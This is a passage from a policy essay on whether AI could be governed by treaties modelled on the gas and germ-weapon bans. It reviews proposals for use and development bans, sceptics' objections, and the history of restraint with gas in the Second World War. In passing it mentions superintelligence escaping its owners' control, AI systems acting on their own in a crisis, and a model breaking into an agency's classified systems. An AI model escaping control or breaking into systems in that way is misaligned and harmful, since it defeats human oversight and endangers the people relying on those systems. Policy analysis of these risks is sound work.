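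A related objection is that society usually adapts to dangerous technology by building defences. Scher and colleagues answer that some attacks may stay cheap and very hard to stop, with biological weapons as a possible example. Even where defence eventually wins, as it might in cybersecurity, attackers would have capable AI for a period while most infrastructure was still exposed. But a ban would also slow repairs, because the owner of a power grid needs capable AI to find the grid's weak points.

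The objection that a ban would concentrate power is harder to dismiss. The draft would put inspectors in data centres, track researchers and give two governments a veto over the decisions of the treaty's technical body. Countries outside the agreement could not buy AI chips without special permission. States without an AI industry could object to this, as states without a chemical industry objected to the export ban proposed in 1925. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. They add that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict exports, and that narrow legal powers and transparency could limit abuse.

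That reply depends on a superintelligence that follows its owners' orders, while the main case for the ban is that nobody knows how to build one that does. The two arguments are compatible, because either an obedient superintelligence or an uncontrolled one would be bad, and nobody can rule out both. But someone convinced that control will fail has to compare the agreement's dangers with extinction, not with rule by a handful of executives.

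Critics can also object that superintelligence does not exist and that nobody can say exactly where it begins. Scher and colleagues define it by its ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which inspectors could hardly test for safely. They would prefer to limit what systems can do, but nobody can predict this before training, so they limit the scale of training instead. They set the limit low, reasoning that it can be relaxed if it proves too strict, whereas a looser one might allow a catastrophe. Such a limit would also stop companies from training many new systems that are probably harmless, including some no larger than models already in use when Scher and colleagues wrote.

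Finally, some states might refuse to join a ban, or join and cheat. Browne and Miotti say that no country has an interest in a technology that could destroy it. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* concedes that a leader who saw a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone might be reckless enough to gamble, but argues that those odds are badly wrong. It adds that leaders who understood that building the technology would be suicide would keep the treaty for their own sake, and that a coalition of major powers could deter the rest.

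The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons show how powerful states act when they see a military advantage in a technology. The talks are an imperfect guide to how states would treat a ban on superintelligence, because autonomous weapons do not threaten to destroy the states that own them. But governments would treat superintelligence differently only if they believed in the danger, and Miotti acknowledges that most policymakers do not yet take it seriously.

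## The case that neither treaty model fits AI

Sceptics question whether governments could write a treaty on AI much as they wrote treaties on chemical and biological weapons, an assumption shared by advocates of use bans and of development bans. Some say AI is too valuable for states to give up. Others say it is too general to define in a treaty, or that the chemical and biological bans worked too badly to copy. Sceptics often make these arguments together, although evidence that settles one may be irrelevant to the others.

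### AI is not a weapon

James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, argues that AI is not a weapon, though it can improve existing weapons and perhaps create new ones. He considers two kinds of agreement against using AI to develop biological weapons. The leaders of China, Russia and the United States could promise not to do such research, or governments could agree on performance thresholds for AI. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among exporting states, sets thresholds for missiles based on range and payload, which engineers can measure. Lewis thinks nobody yet understands AI well enough to set thresholds that would last. He also thinks the leaders are unlikely to make the promise, because China and Russia are preoccupied and the United States would rather talk about trade.

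He therefore considers calls for an international agreement on AI premature. For now he would amend existing non-proliferation agreements, such as the BWC, and he suspects that AI may never need its own treaty.

This proposal has some advantages. The BWC already forbids developing a biological weapon, with or without AI, and President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce it. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, calls this an unexpected political opening. But the treaty is hard to amend, as the 1996 dispute over whether Article I should explicitly mention use showed. It also binds states, while private companies build the leading AI models. Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, complains that these companies do not answer to the existing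 regimes. Even an improved BWC would not address attacks on power grids or a loss of control over AI.

The leaders' promise that Lewis describes would itself be a ban on one use of AI. He seems to disagree with advocates of use bans less about the content of a rule than about whether governments are ready to agree on one.

### Rules without leverage

Muhammad Amir, a doctoral researcher at Deakin University, argues in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* that nuclear arms control, with its red lines, declared thresholds and crisis channels, is the right template for governing AI. But he thinks its means of enforcement do not carry over. A nuclear weapons programme needs rare materials and visible facilities, whereas AI needs data, algorithms, computing power and talent, which are spread across the world economy.

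Amir's main evidence is that American export controls did not stop China from making advanced chips. Within a year of Washington tightening the controls, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone. This shows that one country struggled to deny another a technology it wanted. It is weaker evidence that an agreement between them would fail, though a country that changed its mind could evade the rules in the same way.

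Other sceptics think the leverage exists. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, cite estimates that Western chokepoints in chips and chipmaking tools could last five to ten years. They want the United States to use these chokepoints to hold China back, and they oppose any treaty because they expect China to cheat.

Instead of a pause, Amir proposes restraints that benefit each side whatever its rival does. One is a rule that a human must authorise any use of lethal force. He argues that a commander can want this rule without trusting the enemy, because an army whose machines escalate without permission endangers itself first. That may be too optimistic, since an army that waits for a human decision could lose to one that doesn't, and the United States, Israel and Russia have resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons. His other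 proposal, a direct line between governments for when an automated system raises an alarm, is more plausibly in everyone's interest.

### Military value

Many sceptics believe that states gave up chemical and biological weapons because the weapons had little military use. AI, by contrast, is valuable to both armies and economies. Dodge and Hochberg expect that no country will be able to remain a great power without its own advanced AI.

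History partly supports this argument. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) reviewed attempts to restrict weapons from antiquity to the present and judged that military value matters most in whether states want restraint. Popes banned the use of the crossbow, at least against Christians, in 1097 and 1139, and European armies adopted it anyway. Nuclear weapons cause more suffering than gas, but the states that have them keep them because nothing else is as effective. When President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, his administration saw little military use in them.

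But gas was useful. Scharre and Lamberth point out that the mere threat of it forces enemy troops into masks, in which they see, breathe and shoot less well. Most states gave it up anyway because they judged that the suffering it caused and the likelihood that enemies would reply in kind outweighed this advantage. The Soviet Union also saw value in biological weapons, since it secretly built a huge programme after signing the BWC. Sceptics who cite this programme to show that the BWC failed can hardly also say that states gave up biological weapons only because nobody wanted them.

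Records of how much governments valued a weapon when they renounced it would help settle the historical question. For AI, the relevant value is that of the particular capability a treaty would forbid, which may differ greatly from the value of AI as a whole. A model that finds software flaws is plainly worth having. Miotti reports that the head of the US National Security Agency said Anthropic's Mythos had broken into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. He offers this as a warning, but it also gives any intelligence service a reason to want such a model.

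A model that lets an amateur make a dangerous pathogen adds little to the power of a state that has its own laboratories, and the pathogen could kill that state's citizens. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* recommends "maximum pressure" on Beijing but acknowledges that both countries have an interest in preventing the release of models with certain dangerous capabilities.

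Superintelligence is the hardest case, because its value depends on whether its owner could control it. Advocates of a ban expect countries that understand the danger to hold back, and the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* notes that even North Korea has not used its nuclear weapons, knowing that nobody would win. But North Korea built those weapons in defiance of international law and still has them, so the example is better evidence that states can refrain from using a terrible weapon than that they will refrain from developing one.

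### Naming what to ban

The claim that AI is too general to ban would hold even if AI had no military value. Scharre and Lamberth write that "no AI" lacks the clarity of "no gas". They compare it to a late nineteenth-century pledge of "no industrialization", which would have left unclear whether a civilian railway that carried troops was covered. Dodge and Hochberg call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons. They write that the same model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign, with no difference that an inspector could count. (They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote this part of their article.) In *The Path of Most Resistance*, Dumbacher (2025) prefers to compare artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human-level abilities) to earlier information technologies rather than to weapons.

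This is a problem for use bans as well as development bans. The Geneva Protocol was simple because, between its parties, it forbade every use of gas in war. A use ban for AI would have to permit most uses and forbid a few. Scharre and Lamberth found that rules of this kind have a poor record. Early twentieth-century limits on submarines and aerial bombing that allowed attacks on only some targets collapsed in wartime. Complete bans on particular weapons, including gas, have mostly done better.

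However, governments can ban some AI systems without banning AI as a whole. A machine designed to find and destroy targets by itself is recognisably a weapon, and distinguishing it from civilian image recognition seems no harder than distinguishing a germ weapon from vaccine research. Governments could also forbid attempts to build superintelligence while leaving image recognition lawful. States restricted some products of industrialisation, such as exploding bullets, without banning industrialisation itself. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) adds that states regulate chemical and biological agents according to their effects rather than their physical form, and favours this approach for AI over limits on computing power.

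This reply works well for systems built as weapons but less well for general models. The models that write text now also find software flaws, though text generation might have seemed safe to exempt a few years ago. A ban would therefore have to separate lawful from forbidden abilities within a single model. For that to work in practice, independent evaluators examining the same model would have to agree on whether it could do the forbidden thing.

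Advocates of a development ban avoid some of this difficulty by limiting training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* (2026) objects that AI has no equivalent of tonnage, which the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 used to limit battleships. (That treaty is separate from the 1922 agreement on submarines and gas.) Training compute is the nearest candidate because it is at least a number, but it would be a poor guide to capability over time. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that AI would keep improving under a cap because data and algorithms would keep getting better. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap or, as Scher and colleagues propose, restrict research too. Lewis's doubt about durable thresholds is well founded for compute.

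Spelling out the details of a ban also makes it less attractive. Zvi reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the policy analyst Dean Ball objected to the 2025 statement on superintelligence, arguing that any workable version "would not feel nice to sign".

### The record of earlier agreements

Sceptics also argue that development bans fail even for weapons that a treaty can name. The R Street Institute cites the BWC, under which compliant countries gave up their programmes while the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own. It concludes that the United States should talk to China about AI but accept no binding limits.

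Cheating alone does not prove that a treaty made the world worse, since more states might have built germ weapons openly without the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). It also matters whether the BWC failed because it banned possession or because it had no inspectors.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) offers some help with the question about inspectors. It examines five arrangements: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites; the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear arms; the OPCW; the BWC; and the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which states coordinate their export controls. For each, it describes the purpose, powers and governance, and a case of suspected non-compliance.

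Their main conclusion was that verification is essential. They judged inspections vital to the IAEA and the OPCW, and thought the lack of them had undermined the BWC. They also found that agreements tend to give technologically advanced states extra influence and to reward members with technical help. Enforcement was weak in all the agreements. The IAEA and the OPCW, for instance, depend on the UN Security Council to punish serious violators, and a permanent member can veto the punishment, as Russia did to protect Syria.

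The cases don't fit that conclusion neatly. An Iranian opposition group, not the IAEA, publicly exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and inspectors confirmed the violation afterwards. Inspections under START depended on good relations, and Russia halted them in 2022. Inspectors can evidently help prove cheating, but they may not find it first and cannot stop it. Five case studies also cannot show what states would have done without the agreements.

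Since 2024, researchers have drawn opposite lessons from much the same history. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the CWC as a good model for AI because the OPCW has to monitor chemicals and factories that also have civilian uses. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She argues that the comparison can be useful even if the technologies differ, because it can also show that a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

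More recent evidence is discouraging for any new treaty. Uppsala University (2026) counted 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor. This evidence shows that governments have largely stopped making such agreements, not that the agreements failed while they were in force. Better inspection technology might not lead to new agreements because, as War on the Rocks points out, verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint.

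### Where the positions part

Advocates of use bans, advocates of development bans and many sceptics could all accept a rule against using AI to make biological weapons. They disagree about the following points:

- Whether a promise not to use something restrains a state that still has it. Advocates of use bans think it can. Advocates of development bans reply that a crisis may break the promise, and that an AI system acting on its own never made one.
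- Whether states will give up a capability they value, and what would persuade them to.
- Whether a treaty can separate forbidden AI from the rest, by its purpose, its abilities or the computing power behind it. Lewis says this is not yet possible.
- Whether a ban that some parties secretly break is better than none. The R Street Institute thinks the honest party loses, while Wasil and colleagues would add inspectors.
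- Whether a possession ban can work on a computer file. Inspectors can watch a state burn its nerve gas, but deleting one copy of a model does not show that no others exist.
- Whether a ban on use has to come before a ban on development, as Zanders's account of 1925 suggests.
- How long governments can wait. Lewis thinks a treaty on AI is premature, and Miotti thinks the time to act is running out. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, warn that AI companies can change global security faster than governments can design rules.

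## Retaliation reservations and the non-use of gas in the Second World War

The Second World War is the main test of whether a promise not to use a weapon restrains a state that still owns it. All the major powers had poison gas, and apart from isolated incidents none used it in battle against an enemy that could retaliate with gas. Advocates of use bans can reasonably count this in the Geneva Protocol's favour, although the Protocol did not bind all of those powers, and Italy and Japan both used gas against weaker opponents.

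### How the reservations worked

Britain attached two conditions when it ratified the Protocol in April 1930. The Protocol would bind it only towards other parties, and would "cease to be binding" towards any enemy "whose armed forces, or the armed forces of whose allies, fail to respect" the prohibitions. France, the Soviet Union, Belgium and Romania had already joined on nearly identical terms. India ratified on the same day as Britain, and Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Africa and Portugal followed within three months. Germany, Italy and Poland joined without reservations. *CBW and the Law of War* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 1973) prints the texts of the reservations.

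The first condition added nothing, because the Protocol already bound its parties only "as between themselves". The second was more important, because without it a state attacked with gas might have had to defend its reply as a reprisal. A reprisal is an otherwise illegal act that the law excuses because it aims to make the enemy obey the rules again, and it must be proportionate to the offence. Under the reservation, gas became lawful again between the two enemies for the rest of the war, so a reserving state had given up only the first use of gas. SIPRI doubted that governments could go quite that far, because a reservation must not defeat the purpose of its treaty.

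The words about allies made the release much wider. Suppose Britain is at war with two allied states and only one of them uses gas. Read literally, the reservation lets Britain use gas against both, even if the attack was not on Britain and the state that made it had not joined the Protocol. SIPRI saw an advantage in this, because a state that may suffer for its ally's gas attack has a reason to restrain the ally. But if restraint failed, gas warfare could spread quickly through both alliances.

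Some governments wrote narrower or wider reservations. The Netherlands kept a right to retaliate with gas but not with germs, and a League of Nations draft convention of 1933 would have applied this distinction to all parties. Israel, which joined in 1969, declared that attacks by irregular forces, or by "groups or individuals" operating from an enemy's territory, would also release it from its obligations.

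Many governments have since withdrawn their reservations. Zanders explains that they wanted to avoid contradicting the BWC and CWC. NTI's *Geneva Protocol*, an undated page that NTI stopped updating in April 2026, lists 23 states that still hold reservations. They include the United States, China, India, Israel, Syria and both Koreas, but not Britain, France or Russia. A December 2024 UN General Assembly resolution, *Measures to uphold the authority of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, called on the remaining states to withdraw theirs.

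Most of the 23 states with reservations have joined the CWC, so their reserved right to retaliate with gas has no practical effect. Israel and North Korea have not joined, so their reservations could still matter.

### Who was bound to whom

The United States and Japan signed the Protocol in 1925 but did not ratify it until long after the war, Japan in 1970 and the United States in 1975. President Coolidge sent it to the Senate in January 1926, where it met unexpected opposition, which NTI attributes to lobbying by the chemical industry and the US Army's Chemical Warfare Service. *Legal Aspects of the Geneva Protocol of 1925* (Buergenthal, 1970) reports that William Borah, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, had the Protocol sent back to his committee in December 1926 to avoid a vote. It did not emerge again before the war.

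From 1939 to 1945, the Protocol bound Britain, France, Poland, Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union not to use gas against each other. It did not prohibit them from using gas against Japan or the United States, and it did not bind those two countries. American aircraft could therefore have dropped gas on Berlin without breaching the Protocol, but British aircraft could not.

President Roosevelt partly closed this gap on 8 June 1943. He declared that the "general opinion of civilized mankind" had outlawed such weapons, promised that the United States would not use them unless its enemies did so first, and threatened full retaliation if they did. A later president could have reversed this policy, but according to NTI, the US government believed that the ban on first use had by then become customary law, which would have bound the United States anyway.

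Britain arguably had legal grounds to use gas against Germany first. Japan was using gas in China, and from December 1941 Britain was at war with both Japan and its ally Germany. On a literal reading of the British reservation, Japan's attacks released Britain from its pledge towards Germany. The argument is weaker under general international law, since SIPRI doubts that a state can be punished for an ally's violation that it did not actively support. Britain did not act on the argument, and when Churchill publicly threatened Germany with gas in May 1942, he made the threat conditional on Germany using gas against the Soviet Union.

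### Ethiopia and China

Ethiopia joined the Protocol on 20 September 1935, about two weeks before Italy invaded. Italy had been a party since 1928, so its use of gas was a plain violation by one party against another.

SIPRI's *The Rise of CB Weapons* (1971), the historical volume of the same study, describes how Italian methods developed. The first gas bombs were probably an experiment. The mustard-gas bombs that followed contaminated the ground for only 10 or 20 metres around, and Ethiopian troops learned to avoid the visible fragments. Spraying from aircraft was much more effective. Several planes together could cover an area too wide to escape, spraying left no fragments as a warning, and the Ethiopians had nothing to protect their skin. The Italians sprayed the flanks of their advancing columns to prevent ambushes, repeatedly attacked the communications centre at Korem, and sprayed retreating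 troops to stop them regrouping.

Some writers think gas decided the war, and one estimated that it saved Italy nine months or more. SIPRI concludes that it probably shortened the war without changing the result.

Japan used gas in China on a larger scale and for much longer. China claimed 889 gas incidents before 1939. In one engagement in July 1938, Japanese troops covered an infantry assault with irritant smoke from about 18,000 candles along a nine-kilometre front. After the war, Japanese officers admitted using irritants, which they considered lawful because they caused no death or permanent injury, but denied using anything deadlier. SIPRI finds the denial hard to believe because many varied reports contradict it and the officers feared prosecution.

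The best-documented case is the battle of Ichang in October 1941, which an American officer investigated. Chinese troops had retaken the city and were attacking the hills beyond it when the Japanese bombarded them with a mixture of mustard gas and lewisite, both blistering agents. The Chinese reported 1,600 gas casualties, of whom 600 died. The troops had no gas masks and were barefoot or in straw sandals.

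According to one Japanese training pamphlet, a little irritant smoke could frighten an enemy "poorly equipped with gas protective materials" enough for a small force to take a strong position.

### Near-decisions in Europe

British commanders came close to planning a breach of the Protocol in 1940. That June Sir John Dill, the head of the army, proposed using gas against German troops if they landed in Britain. SIPRI finds some evidence that the British would have done so if the invaders had gained a foothold. The British expected ordinary weapons to be enough, but considered stopping a landing so important that they were prepared to disregard any constraint. The German army expected them to use gas. Hermann Ochsner, the general who commanded its chemical troops, later wrote that his side had to allow for gas sprayed from aircraft and for belts of mustard gas behind the beaches. Germany never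 invaded, so we can't know whether the British government would have given the order.

Germany's restraint in its early campaigns can be explained largely without law or deterrence. Its armies relied on speed, and gas would have contaminated ground they wanted to cross and filled supply lines with protective gear. Ochsner gave the same reasons for not using gas in the invasion of the Soviet Union. When partisans began attacking German supply lines there, some officers suggested gassing them in their tunnels and bunkers. By then, Ochsner thought this would give the Allies an excuse to use gas on every front, and perhaps against German cities.

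All sides built up large stocks as the war went on. SIPRI estimates about 135,000 tons of chemical agents for the United States, 70,000 for Germany, 35,000 for Britain and 7,500 for Japan. The German figure is uncertain, with other estimates ranging from 62,000 tons to a Soviet claim of 250,000. No reliable figure exists for the Soviet Union.

Germany also had nerve agents, which the Allies lacked. Its chemists had discovered tabun and sarin, both far deadlier than mustard gas, and the army had filled large numbers of bombs with tabun. Britain dumped 13,000 tons of captured tabun bombs at sea in 1955 and 1956 alone, a figure that presumably includes the casings.

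The Normandy landings of June 1944 were probably Germany's best opportunity to use gas. Omar Bradley, who commanded the American ground troops, wrote that even a light sprinkling of mustard gas on Omaha Beach could have made his troops lose their foothold. The head of the US Chemical Warfare Service thought heavy gas attacks might have delayed the invasion by six months. Germany reportedly issued orders to use gas and then cancelled them.

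On 6 July 1944, while German V-1 flying bombs were hitting London, Churchill asked his chiefs of staff for a "cold-blooded calculation" of whether using gas would benefit Britain. He wrote that he would use it only if it were a matter of life or death or would shorten the war by a year, and he thought it absurd to bring morality into the question. The planners advised against it, and Churchill gave way unconvinced, complaining that he could not fight "the parsons and the warriors at the same time". SIPRI records a related proposal to gas the V-1 launching sites, which failed because it would have diverted aircraft from the fighting in France. Eisenhower, the Allied commander, also opposed it.

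In the autumn of 1944 the Nazi leaders Robert Ley, Joseph Goebbels and Martin Bormann pressed for the use of nerve agents. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, testified that he had diverted raw materials from the gas factories to prevent it. According to Speer, Hitler raised the idea of using gas against the Soviet army at a military conference and dropped it when nobody spoke in favour. After the bombing of Dresden in February 1945, Goebbels demanded nerve-agent attacks on the British. Speer had good reason to present himself favourably at his trial, so his account of his own role deserves some caution. But the sources agree that army officers were generally opposed.

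### Near-decisions in the Pacific

The Japanese army used gas against Chinese troops, but a reference work from ABC-CLIO describes Japan as careful to avoid using it against American or British troops. The army's General Staff could authorise gas in China, but using it against Western powers required a decision by the Emperor. When the army asked to use gas during the fighting for the Mariana Islands in 1944, the prime minister, General Tojo, refused. That summer Japan withdrew its chemical weapons from forward areas so that no local commander could provoke American retaliation.

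American leaders came closer to using gas as the war went on. According to one account, the Joint Chiefs of Staff approved a gas bombardment of Iwo Jima and Roosevelt rejected it, though historians have strongly questioned the story. General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, favoured gas for clearing the caves and tunnels of Okinawa, and General Joseph Stilwell recommended considering it for the planned invasion of Kyushu. Before the atomic bomb became available, the Chemical Warfare Service estimated that gas bombing of Japanese cities could cause five to ten million casualties.

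The planners still had reasons to hesitate. They overestimated Japan's ability to wage gas warfare, and worried that Japan would retaliate against civilians in China, Manchuria and Korea. Supply was also a problem. For the Kyushu landings, the Americans wanted 32,000 tons of chemical weapons to be able to retaliate for sixty days, and estimated that using gas first would take four times as much.

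Both sides also feared that the use of gas would spread between the two theatres. Marshall said in 1947 that the Americans had not used gas against Japan mainly because Churchill and the British opposed it, fearing that Germany would then gas England. Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, told interrogators that Germany would have done so. Japan worried that German use of gas in Europe would bring American retaliation on Japanese cities. The wording about allies in the reservations followed much the same logic, although neither Japan nor the United States had joined the Protocol.

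### Why the gas stayed in store

Historians have offered four main explanations for the non-use of gas in the Second World War: fear of retaliation, the habits of armed forces, a moral and legal taboo, and lack of preparation. Each has different implications for who would be expected to use gas and when.

| Attacker and opponent | Did the Protocol bind the attacker? | Could the opponent reply with gas? | Gas in battle |
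|---|---|---|---|
| Italy against Ethiopia | Yes | No | Used |
| Japan against China | No | Hardly at all | Used |
| Britain against Germany | Yes | Yes | Not used, but considered in 1940 and 1944 |
| Germany against Britain | Yes | Yes | Not used |
| Germany against the Soviet Union | Yes | Germany believed so | No sustained use |
| Japan against the United States | No | Yes | No sustained use |
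| United States against Japan | No | Weakly, though planners thought otherwise | Not used |

If the Protocol's legal force had been decisive, the states bound by it would have abstained from using gas and the others would have felt free to use it. The table shows no such pattern. Italy used gas although it was bound, and the United States and Japan, which were not bound, did not fight each other with it.

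#### Fear of retaliation

Frederic Brown, an American army officer, argued in *Chemical Warfare* (1968) that fear of retaliation did much to prevent the use of gas, as did the failure of armed forces to absorb it into their ordinary planning. SIPRI, which draws heavily on Brown's research, concludes that fear of retaliation, especially against cities, was the main restraint on the Allies for most of the war, and on Germany after it lost control of the air. If this is right, we would expect states to use gas against opponents who cannot retaliate and withhold it from those who can.

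That explanation fits the table better than any other. Japan is the most useful case because the same army, with the same weapons and no obligation under the Protocol towards either enemy, used gas freely in China but not against the Americans.

Belligerents also behaved as though they feared gas warfare. Churchill told his staff in January 1941 to keep British precautions against gas out of the newspapers and off the BBC, in case Germany used them as an excuse to attack. Germany kept its chemical weapons inside its own borders, although this would have delayed any retaliation. Early in the German invasion, Soviet chemical units reportedly could not use smoke screens because their commanders feared that Germany would mistake the smoke for gas or pretend to.

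But in 1940 British commanders were ready to use gas first, although German bombers could reach British cities. Germany had the advantage in any gas war against cities until about mid-1943 but did not start one. In 1945 Japan could do little harm to the United States itself, yet the Americans did not use gas. Fear of reprisals against Chinese civilians may partly explain this, though it is doubtful that it weighed much with planners who were already burning Japanese cities.

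The cases that best fit the retaliation explanation also have another possible explanation. Ethiopian and Chinese troops could not reply with gas, but they also had almost no protection against it, whereas German, British and American soldiers had both gas and masks. Italy and Japan may therefore have used gas simply because it worked against unprotected troops, and the Japanese pamphlet supports this reading. The record is not clear enough to separate this motive from the lack of any fear of retaliation. Fear of retaliation is still needed to explain why Germany did not use gas in Normandy, where it could have worked very well despite the Allies' masks.

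#### The habits of armed forces

Jeffrey Legro, a political scientist, argued in *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995) that armed forces' established ways of fighting decided whether restraint held. He compared gas with submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of cities, which governments had also tried to restrain before the war. Britain and Germany could retaliate against each other with all three, yet restraint lasted only for gas. Legro attributed this to the fact that submarines and bombers suited what their services wanted to do, whereas most officers saw gas as a nuisance.

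This is a serious difficulty for any explanation that relies on retaliation alone. It also explains well why Germany did not use gas in its campaigns of 1939 to 1941. German doctrine gave junior commanders freedom to act, while gas required neighbouring units to coordinate every move. Gas was also harder to plan for because its effects changed with the wind.

Legro's explanation works much less well for Japan, since the habits of a single army cannot explain why it treated two enemies so differently. SIPRI reports that Japanese commanders accepted gas as a standard weapon, without much enthusiasm. Dill's 1940 proposal also fits the explanation poorly, because it came from the top of an army that supposedly disliked gas, though other British officers objected to the proposal.

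#### A moral and legal taboo

In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), Richard Price, also a political scientist, argued that decades of condemnation had made gas seem different in kind from other weapons, whatever its actual effects. Such a taboo should make leaders reluctant to use gas even when it would help them. Roosevelt fits this well. His hatred of gas reportedly left the United States poorly prepared for gas warfare in 1941, and Brown found that officials could seriously discuss using gas only after he died in April 1945. Roosevelt's naval adviser, Admiral William Leahy, thought gas would violate Christian ethics and the laws of war. Hitler also reportedly disliked gas, having been gassed in the First World War.

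Germany was meanwhile murdering Jews and other prisoners with gas on an enormous scale, so any taboo that restrained its government applied only to the use of gas on the battlefield. Churchill's minute of July 1944 shows no sign that he felt such a taboo himself, though his complaint about "the parsons" suggests he thought other people's objections mattered.

Price explains Italy's use of gas in Ethiopia by arguing that Europeans saw the ban as a rule among "civilised" nations and were readier to excuse gas in colonial wars. That may be true, and it would help explain why Italy expected to go unpunished. But on this account the taboo protected the same states that could defend themselves, so its effect is hard to distinguish from that of fear of retaliation.

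The taboo's clearest effects were probably indirect. Public feeling made large gas programmes politically difficult before the war and led political leaders to take decisions about gas away from generals. An American order of 1934 had authorised the use of gas from the first day of a war. The army and navy rescinded it in 1942, and from that December even retaliation needed the president's approval.

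#### Lack of preparation

At the outbreak of war, no country had enough gas for a long campaign. SIPRI thinks stocks were too small to use except as a last resort until 1941 or 1942. Germany lacked protective equipment for its own troops when it invaded Poland and France. If these shortages explain why gas was not used, we would expect states to have used it once they had enough.

Governments that had tens of thousands of tons of gas in store by 1944 still did not use it. SIPRI argues that stocks were too small or too widely scattered for a large campaign, and the estimates for Kyushu support this. But the shortage was partly a choice, since German factories ran on average at only 10 to 12 per cent of capacity and could have made much more. Lack of preparation therefore explains why gas was unavailable at certain moments better than it explains why governments allowed the shortage.

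Small stocks and tactics unsuited to gas seem enough to explain why it was not used in the early campaigns. After 1942 the threat of retaliation looks like the most important restraint, with personal aversion to gas mattering most in Washington. The Protocol probably helped by keeping gas separate from ordinary weapons and by drawing a clear line, so that each side would notice if its enemy crossed it. It did not protect those who had no other way to deter an attack.

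### What retaliation would require from an AI use ban

A ban on using AI to attack power grids could work in the same way. Each state would keep models capable of such attacks but refrain from attacking because the other could retaliate. For this to work, a state would have to know who had attacked it and have some means of retaliating.

The war showed that a conventional attack can be mistaken for a chemical one. In October 1943 a British raid on the German city of Kassel killed more than 5,000 people, most of them by carbon monoxide and lack of oxygen in the fires. The bodies had turned such strange colours that officials thought the British had dropped gas. According to an account that SIPRI quotes, Germany began preparing to retaliate with gas but stopped when post-mortem examinations showed the mistake.

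German officials were wrong about the weapon but knew whose bombers had dropped it. After a blackout caused by AI, a government might be unsure about both, since the cause could be an attack by a hostile state or criminal group, or an ordinary software fault. If investigators needed months to identify the attacker, leaders would have to either strike back at a country that might be innocent or let the attack go unanswered, and both would weaken the ban.

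States could follow Israel's reservation and hold each other responsible for private groups operating from their territory. This would give governments a reason to police such groups, but it would also let a small group start a conflict between two states that had both kept their promises.

Countries without advanced AI would have the least protection, as Ethiopia and China did, because a powerful state could attack their grids without fearing retaliation in kind. An ally might promise to retaliate for them, but the precedent is poor. Roosevelt warned Japan in 1942 that the United States would retaliate if it used gas against China. Reports of Japanese gas attacks continued into late 1943, but the United States never responded with gas. Economic punishment also failed in Ethiopia, where Italy kept using gas despite League of Nations sanctions.

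Even powerful states differ in how much they depend on computers. A country whose hospitals, banks and water supply rely on connected systems has more to lose from an exchange of AI attacks than one that can manage without them. Britain was in a similar position with gas, since its crowded cities made it perhaps the most vulnerable of the belligerents, but it could still threaten German cities in return. A state with little digital infrastructure might not fear a reply in kind, in which case deterrence would have to rely on sanctions or conventional force.

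Deterrence also depends on what each side believes about the other's weapons, and in the war those beliefs were often wrong. German experts assumed that the Allies had discovered nerve agents too. They took the disappearance of insecticide research from American publications as a sign of this, but the Americans were hiding their work on DDT. The mistake probably made Germany more cautious. The Allies had no confirmed knowledge of Germany's nerve agents until they captured some in April 1945, so those weapons could not deter them.

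Governments have similar reasons to hide AI systems that can break into computers, because a rival that learns how an attack works can fix the flaw it exploits. A state may then underestimate its victim's ability to retaliate and launch an attack that better information would have deterred.

A use ban that relies on retaliation in kind also conflicts with a ban on building the systems, because each party must have a dangerous model to make its threat believable. Keeping large numbers of AI systems in reserve would itself be dangerous if they might escape their owners' control.

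Some wartime precautions could help regardless of what the other side does. Governments could require the head of government's approval before anyone used AI to attack critical infrastructure, as the United States did for gas. They could also keep the relevant models away from field units, as Germany and Japan eventually did with chemical weapons. Both measures would reduce the risk of a junior officer starting such an attack by mistake.

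Protection also matters, particularly for weaker states. Gas did the most damage where soldiers had no masks. Similarly, an attacker would have less reason to break the ban if the power grid it wanted to attack were well secured. Richer countries could help poorer ones find and repair flaws in their systems before anyone exploited them. But the models best at finding flaws for a defender are also useful to an attacker, so this help would spread some of the capability that the ban was meant to keep unused.

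## Why biological weapons came under a development and possession ban in 1972

After the Second World War, states could still lawfully make and keep gas and germ weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) ended this for germ weapons, and was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons of mass destruction. American records suggest that the treaty succeeded largely because the United States had already decided it could do without these weapons. Governments may consider the AI systems that campaigners want to ban much more valuable than germ weapons.

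### Britain separates germs from gas

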